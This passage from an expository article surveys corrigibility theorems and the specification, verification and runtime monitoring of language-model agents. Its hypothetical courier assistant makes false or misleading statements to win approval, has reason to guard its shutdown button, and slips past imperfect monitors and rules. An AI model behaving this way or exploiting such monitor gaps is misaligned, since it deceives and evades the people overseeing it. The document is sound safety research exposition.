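$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3>\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4>\frac{2B}{c}\,\alpha_5$$

Here c must be the size of the smallest possible penalty for impact, which is 0.5 in the example. Waiting is then always better than acting at once. The worst result of waiting is 200 − 110 − 100 − 20 = −30, while the best result of acting is −200 + 110 + 20 = −70. The proof doesn't use the weight for switch access, because the game assumes that waiting leaves the switch working.

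Nayebi calls this order of priority lexicographic but combines the parts in a weighted sum of ordinary numbers, so a large enough gain in a lower part can outweigh a small enough risk to a higher one. This sum is also a single reward, so the impossibility result applies to it in any environment where the assistant can overwrite its own rewards. The version published in 2026 adds a penalty for changes to the assistant's values.

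The difference affects the theorem's claim that every message from an optimal assistant is true. Suppose the courier is 99.9% sure that the short road is clear, and the human approves the trip only if the courier says so. The trip is worth 10 on a clear road and −20 on a closed one. If the courier stays silent, it gets 110 for truthfulness and nothing for the task. If it says that the road is clear, it expects 109.78 for truthfulness and 9.97 for the task, which is a higher total if the impact is the same. So the optimal courier says that the road is clear, and is wrong one time in a thousand. Nayebi's proof replaces each false sentence with a true one, but the courier doesn't know which of its sentences are false. The argument works for sentences the assistant can check with certainty, such as "my sensor reports a clear road".

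A true message can still mislead by leaving something out. Among the true, low-impact messages, the assistant picks the one with the highest expected task utility, given how the human is likely to respond.

Corrigibility also doesn't guarantee good results. In Nayebi's example, acting is worth −2 and shutting down −1, and a careless human approves everything. The assistant satisfies all the single-round conditions and still does harm. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes that shutdown is worth at least 0 on average, and that the human switches the assistant off whenever acting looks worse than shutdown.

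### Learned utilities and repeated rounds

A second theorem covers an assistant that has learned its utility imperfectly. With the example weights, the probability that it acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most

$$\left(\tfrac1{40}+\tfrac1{80}+\tfrac1{10}\right)\varepsilon\approx 0.14\,\varepsilon$$

where ε is its planning error plus four times the error in its utility. To keep the bound below 1%, ε has to stay below about 0.07, although the total utility can range from −580 to 330. The abstract describes the error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem limits the error in every possible history. A learned utility can be accurate on average and still be far off in a rare situation.

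The guarantees are much weaker for an assistant that acts over many rounds and creates other agents. Nayebi requires every agent the assistant creates to have the same five-part utility. The assistant therefore doesn't have to prove anything about its successors, so Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle, but the requirement rules out successors with a different design.

The safety margin in each round must also exceed anything the assistant could gain later by violating a condition now. Nayebi calculates that, even in the best case, weights alone can ensure this only if the discount factor is below 1/3, which means a reward five rounds away counts for less than 1/200 of its value. For higher factors, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards. But if the same cap applies in every round, it also limits the margin. If the discount factor is 1/2 or more, the bound on later gains is at least as large as the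 most one round can offer.

With a discount factor of 0.3, a bound of one in a million on the probability of failure in the first round grows to about 7% over ten rounds. The guarantee of a net benefit requires the lowest expected task utility in any safe history to be at least B, which is also the highest possible utility. If the two are equal, the guarantee allows no error.

### Deciding whether an arbitrary agent is safe

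An attacker could replace the five-part utility with something else. Nayebi proves that no program can correctly decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Given any program P, one can build an agent that runs P, does something catastrophic if P finishes, and otherwise does nothing. A program that could decide whether this agent is safe could also decide whether P ever finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every P.

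The theorem doesn't rule out verifying a particular agent, or a class of agents with finitely many states. A suggester–verifier agent doesn't need a general test, because it rejects any successor that comes without a proof.

Limiting the question to a fixed number of steps also makes it easier. If each step finishes and has finitely many possible outcomes, a computer can try every run, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of steps. Nayebi claims a much faster method, which runs the agent repeatedly, adds noise to protect private data, and estimates how often the agent violates a condition.

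Nayebi defines an agent as safe if it has zero probability of a violation within the chosen number of steps, but that test accepts any agent whose estimated violation rate is below 1/4. An agent that ignored the shutdown button on one run in ten would usually pass. Sampling more runs and lowering the limit would catch that agent, but no number of samples can establish that the probability of a violation is exactly zero.

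### Preferences that break the axioms

Nayebi's utility is a weighted sum, so it satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safe agents need incomplete preferences, which violate the completeness axiom, and non-Archimedean preferences, such as truly lexicographic ones, which violate the continuity axiom.

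The courier illustrates why incomplete preferences might help with shutdown. If shutdown and a delivery are both worth 6, the courier has no reason to interfere with the button. But if a customer's tip raises the delivery's value to 7, the courier has a reason to guard the button. With incomplete preferences, it can prefer a delivery worth 7 to one worth 6 without ranking either against shutdown. The designer then has to specify separately what the courier does when its preferences don't rank its options.

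Non-Archimedean preferences would give the strict priority that a weighted sum lacks. A courier that put truthfulness absolutely before its task would not say that the road was clear while it had any doubt, so it could hardly ever tell the human anything useful about the road.

Nayebi's first theorem shows that ordinary numerical utilities can make an assistant wait for approval, because waiting is always available and the possible gain from the task is limited. Strict priority matters when the agent can't be sure it will comply, as with the courier's statement about the road.

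## Specifying and checking language-model agents

In many newer agents, a language model chooses the actions. It reads a request, writes out some reasoning and then issues a tool call, a structured command such as take(short) that ordinary software carries out.

AJPF could check the Gwendolen courier because the courier's beliefs were facts in a list and its plans were entries in a library. A language-model courier has neither. It may write "the short road is clear" before it leaves, but that sentence is only more output, and it need not match whatever inside the model settled the choice of road. A checker also has no set of plans to explore, since the model can write almost any text and may answer the same request differently the next time. Developers therefore check things that the model produces or works within:

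- a plan, which is a list of actions that the model writes in advance
- a single tool call, just before the software carries it out
- a workflow, which is a fixed graph of steps, with the model doing the work inside each step.

Dantas and colleagues divide the research into specification (turning what people want into a formal property), verification (checking whether a plan or workflow satisfies it) and enforcement (intervening when it doesn't). They searched six databases in May 2026 and reviewed 38 studies. They then assessed nine of the field's main claims using GRADE, a scheme for rating confidence in a body of evidence. They rated none of the claims "High", two "Moderate" and seven "Very Low", the lowest rating, which means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. Most of the seven rest on one or two studies in a narrow domain.

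Even these ratings are lenient, because Dantas and colleagues start every claim at "High", while GRADE starts observational studies at "Low". The search also missed some studies. When three of the team screened a repeat search in September, they agreed on ten more that had been available in May. The percentages below are therefore best read as results of particular experiments.

### From a sentence to a formula

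Suppose a manager tells the courier's developers: "Check the short road before you take it." A language model could translate this into any of three LTL formulas, all of them grammatical:

| Plan | check R ¬take(short) | ¬take(short) U check | □(take(short) → ◇check) |
|---|---|---|---|
| load, check, take(short) | true | true | false |
| load, take(long) | true | false | true |
| load, take(short), check | false | false | true |

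The first formula is correct. The second also requires a check on trips that use the long road. The third requires a check during or after the trip, so the plan the manager wanted to forbid satisfies it and the plan the manager wanted does not. A verifier given the third formula would approve the bad plan with a valid proof.

The Planetarium benchmark tests how well language models translate plain-language descriptions into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes a planning problem by its starting facts, its goal, and the conditions and effects of each action. GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations meant the same as the reference answer. The best fine-tuned model matched the reference's meaning 34.2% of the time. An error can be as simple as leaving out part of the goal. If the request is "deliver the parcel and come back to the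 depot" and the translated goal is only "delivered", a plan in which the courier never returns counts as correct.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models probably do better, but Dantas and colleagues found no study with an error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks. They rate their confidence in the Planetarium figures "Very Low". One of the two claims they rate "Moderate" is that models write grammatical LTL over 90% of the time. Grammar is easier to get right because a parser can check it.

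Several methods are meant to reduce the errors. NL2LTL restricts the model to a set of formula templates, NL2Spec prompts the user to clarify ambiguous phrases, and hierarchical semantic decomposition splits a long requirement into simpler ones. None of them guarantees that the formula means what the user intended. A manager who can't read LTL could still pick the right formula from the table by deciding which of the three plans are acceptable, but someone has to come up with plans that distinguish the formulas.

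### Why long plans defeat a checker

Checking a fixed list of actions against a formula is easy. For check R ¬take(short), a tool builds a machine with two states, "unchecked" and "checked". The machine starts in "unchecked" and moves to "checked" when it reads the action check. If it reads take(short) while in "unchecked", the plan violates the formula. The plan "load, take(short), check" fails at its second action. The tool reads the list only once.

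A language-model agent's next action usually depends on what its last tool call returned, so its plan is seldom a fixed list and the model checker needs a Kripke structure. This is a graph of states in which each state is labelled with the facts true in it and has arrows to the possible next states. If each step can succeed or fail, 20 steps allow about a million runs, and 200 steps allow about 10⁶⁰. A model checker can merge runs that reach the same state, but not runs in which the agent has edited different files or sent different messages, because those lead to different states.

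According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while repairing a large piece of software may take hundreds. Many agents never write a full plan, so there is no full plan to check before they start. One tool examines robot plans through a sliding window and worked best with a window of five actions. A five-action window alone can't show whether the courier checked the road six actions earlier.

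The graph can also be wrong. Ramani and others had language models translate plans into Kripke structures, and GPT-5 then achieved an F1 score of 96.3%, which falls with both false alarms and missed violations, at classifying plans by whether they met their specifications. Nobody established that the structures accurately represented the plans, so some of the correct verdicts may have come from incorrect structures.

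### Checking a controller that the model wrote

One way around the length problem is to verify a short controller that the language model writes once. Arya and colleagues do this for the grid robot described earlier. The model writes an ordered list of rules, such as "allow any move that brings you closer to the goal and can't slip into the obstacle's path". PRISM then checks the list on a given map.

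If a rule list fails, the model gets a report showing where it failed. In one round, a rule list kept the robot clear of the moving obstacle with probability 0.187, below the required 0.7. The report identified the rule responsible and a state in which that rule allowed a risky move. The model added "not risky" to the rule, which removed such moves on every map. The prompt bans all numbers except 0 and 1 to discourage rules that fit only one map.

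The resulting lists passed on about 90% of maps that the model had not seen, compared with at most 77% for other methods of producing reusable controllers. Checking a stored list was 15 to 103 times faster than computing a new policy for each map. By default, the robot doesn't start on a map where no list passes.

The guarantee depends on the map and the slip probabilities, but not on the language model, because PRISM would reject a bad list whoever wrote it. The task must also be small enough to write down as a Markov decision process, which rules out requests such as "sort out this customer's complaint".

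### Lean4Agent

A workflow is easier to verify than an open-ended plan because the developer has listed its steps. A tool called AgentProof checks workflow graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Of the 18 workflows in its evaluation, 27% had structural defects and 55% violated a policy on human approval.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, go further and describe workflows in the proof assistant Lean. A step has a Lean type that records which variables it reads and writes, what kind of data each variable holds, what kind of step it is and what instruction the model receives. Other types describe the connections between steps, such as sequences, branches, loops and parallel paths. Suppose the courier's workflow is:

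1. check_roads, which writes a road report
2. choose_road, which reads the report and writes the name of a road
3. drive, which reads the name.

Lean can then check that every step is reachable and that some earlier step supplies each variable a step reads.

A second layer gives each step preconditions and postconditions, much like the Hoare triples for GOAL. The postcondition of check_roads might be that the report has an entry for each road, and choose_road might have this as its precondition. Lean checks that the conditions established earlier imply the ones needed later. Some conditions concern what the model's context contains. For example, verification fails if the instruction for choose_road mentions "the closure you found above" but that kind of step runs without the earlier conversation.

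Other conditions apply to the whole graph. For example, when a model answers a multiple-choice question, its verdict on one option must not influence its verdict on the next. Of 40 workflows for answering questions about research papers, 21 failed verification with the whole-graph conditions included, and 8 failed without them.

All of this needs an assumption about the language model, which Wang, Huang and colleagues call LLMExec. For a step v and a context Π, meaning everything established so far:

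$$\Pi\models\mathrm{pre}\ \rightarrow\ \exists\,\Pi'\,\big(\Pi'=\mathrm{LLM}(v,\Pi)\ \wedge\ \Pi'\models\mathrm{post}\big)$$

The formula requires only that, if the precondition is true, running the step *can* produce a context Π′ in which the postcondition is true, so a courier that picks the closed road nine times out of ten satisfies it.

To test whether verification is useful, Wang, Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write many workflows for two benchmarks. For each benchmark they picked three workflows that passed verification and three that failed, and ran them with five other models:

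| Task | Passed verification | Failed verification | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hard software repairs | 58.27% | 43.47% | 14.80 points |
| 100 questions about AI papers | 36.60% | 27.53% | 9.07 points |

The paper's main result, 11.94%, is this average difference in percentage points. Three workflows per group is a small sample, and the ones that passed may have been better written in general. A repair experiment is more convincing. One software workflow that had failed verification used steps that couldn't see the earlier conversation. After the step type was changed, the workflow passed, and its success rate rose from 52% to 62% with GPT-5.2 and from 48% to 60% with GLM-5.

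LeanEvolve revises a verified workflow after an unsuccessful run by finding the step whose postcondition failed and having a language model rewrite it. This raised the share of solved software problems from 56.93% to 64.40%, the other headline gain of 7.47 percentage points. Part of the gain may come from having a second attempt, because the revision can use the test results and the new workflow runs on the same problem. On a small set of paper questions that the models had first got wrong, revisions guided by the formal diagnosis solved about 7 percentage points more than revisions without it.

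None of these scores proves that an agent is safe. Workflows that passed verification still failed on about 42% of the software problems. These failures don't contradict the Lean proof, which assumes that each step can do its job and covers only how the steps fit together. The benchmarks also measure task completion rather than safety. A workflow for deleting a customer's records could pass every check if the right information passes between its steps.

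A language model writes the conditions from each step's instruction. By a manual count, 36 of the 1,460 conditions were wrong, and correcting them changed no verdict. A program can't test another 158, so a language model must judge after a run whether they were met.

### Following a rule from trigger to action

Runtime enforcement avoids the problem of long plans by looking at one action at a time. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for this. Their introductory example is a rule for an assistant with access to a bank account:

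```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Suppose a user asks the assistant to send $100 to Bob.

1. The language model issues a Transfer call with Bob as the recipient.
2. AgentSpec intercepts the call before the banking tool runs, and finds the rules whose trigger is Transfer.
3. It evaluates the check, in which "!" means "not". If Bob is the user's son, the condition is false, the rule does nothing and the money goes out.
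4. If Bob is a new colleague, the condition is true. AgentSpec pauses the agent and asks the user, who can approve the transfer or cancel it.

A rule can instead stop the agent, carry out another action the designer has chosen, or ask a language model to reconsider. The last option gives no guarantee, since the model may reach the same conclusion. A change in the surroundings, such as a pedestrian appearing in front of a self-driving car, can also trigger a rule, as can the end of the task.

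In LTL, the rule enforces □(transfer → (family ∨ approved)), but "family" means whatever the function is_to_family_member returns. If that function compares only first names, the transfer to the colleague goes through without a request for approval. The cruise-control agent had the same weakness, because it received "the gap is safe" as a percept.

In tests, hand-written rules prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions, all hazardous actions in a set of household robot tasks, and all traffic violations in a set of driving scenarios. Evaluating a rule took milliseconds. Wang, Poskitt and Sun also had OpenAI's o1 write rules. For the household robots, 95.56% of the actions that o1's rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the hazardous actions. Its driving rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. A missing rule is harder to notice than a bad one, because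 nothing flags the action it should have forbidden.

### Safe actions and finished tasks

Blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that an agent completes its tasks safely. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of the unsafe actions of agents handling customer transactions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly.

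Part of the gap arises because the chance of missing at least one unsafe action grows with the number attempted. If an agent attempts ten unsafe actions during a task and the monitor catches each with probability 0.94, independently of the others, it catches all ten only 54% of the time. The larger part arises because blocking an action removes one way of doing the task without supplying a safe one, and the agents seldom found a safe one themselves. The experiment used two small models, so stronger models might find safe alternatives more often. Dantas and colleagues call this the most consequential finding in their survey but rate it "Very Low" because nobody has replicated it. Two other benchmarks show a similar gap in different settings. On one, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while satisfying all the safety constraints.

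Tests of a system called Agent-C suggest that the method of intervention matters. Agent-C intervenes while the model is still writing a tool call. An automatic solver rules out continuations that would break a temporal rule, such as a requirement to verify the customer before reading an account, and the model chooses among the rest. On retail and airline tasks, this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task completion rate from 66.1% to 70.6%. However, compliance is measured against the translated rules, so the agent would also score 100% on a badly translated rule.

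To warn of violations in advance, ProbGuard learns a Markov chain from an agent's past runs and computes the probability that the current run will lead to one. In driving tests it predicted violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms. For household agents it cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, while the agents still completed 80.4% of tasks. Its forecasts depend on the agent behaving as it did in the recorded runs, which is doubtful after a change of language model.

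### What AI-written proofs change

Until recently, proving much about the software around an agent required too much labor to be practical. Verifying seL4, the kernel of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. Language models now write such proofs. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a set of 423 specifications in Lean. Within 50 calls per problem, the model produced code with a valid proof for 95.0% of them.

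If a model generates a nonsensical proof, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again, as Kleppmann notes in *Prediction* (2025).

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the largest example so far, a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs that it found. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs. Unlike such testing, which covers only the inputs it tries, a proof covers all inputs up to a limit. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports about 1.5 million lines of proof per library, far more than any person would read.

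EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the theorems cover 239 test programs, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. This does not establish that the libraries are secure or that they compute correct answers.

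Errors can also remain outside the part that a proof covers. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* concerns lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. According to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the application code but did find two bugs in code the proofs didn't cover, including one in the runtime, the support code that compiled Lean programs rely on. Proofs about machine code can cover more of the system. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof that covers everything a Linux process does while running one particular program, so the result doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

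Some of this work has already reached agent software. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Claude Opus 5.5 formalised Anthropic's own toolkit for building agents, mostly in Lean, and produced 16 proposed bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs but note that it doesn't establish whether the code is correct. As proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company that sells this expertise, but the Planetarium results support the same conclusion.

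Foster advises verifying a small mechanism outside the agent. For a language-model agent, a natural candidate is the gate between the model and its tools. One could try to prove that no transfer reaches the bank unless is_to_family_member returned "true" or the user approved. The theorem would cover any text the model might output, much as AJPF supplies every combination of percepts. It would therefore hold for every language model, including future ones, and proving it would not require examining the model's billions of parameters.

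For the same reason, such a theorem proves nothing about the model's own choices. The model may request a transfer of the wrong amount to the right Bob, or never request anything useful. A gate can guarantee that the courier never takes the short road unchecked, but it can't guarantee ◇delivered, because the model might keep checking roads forever. Even to guarantee that the courier leaves the depot, a designer has to add a fallback, such as a verified program that takes the long road if the courier hasn't left after 20 tool calls.
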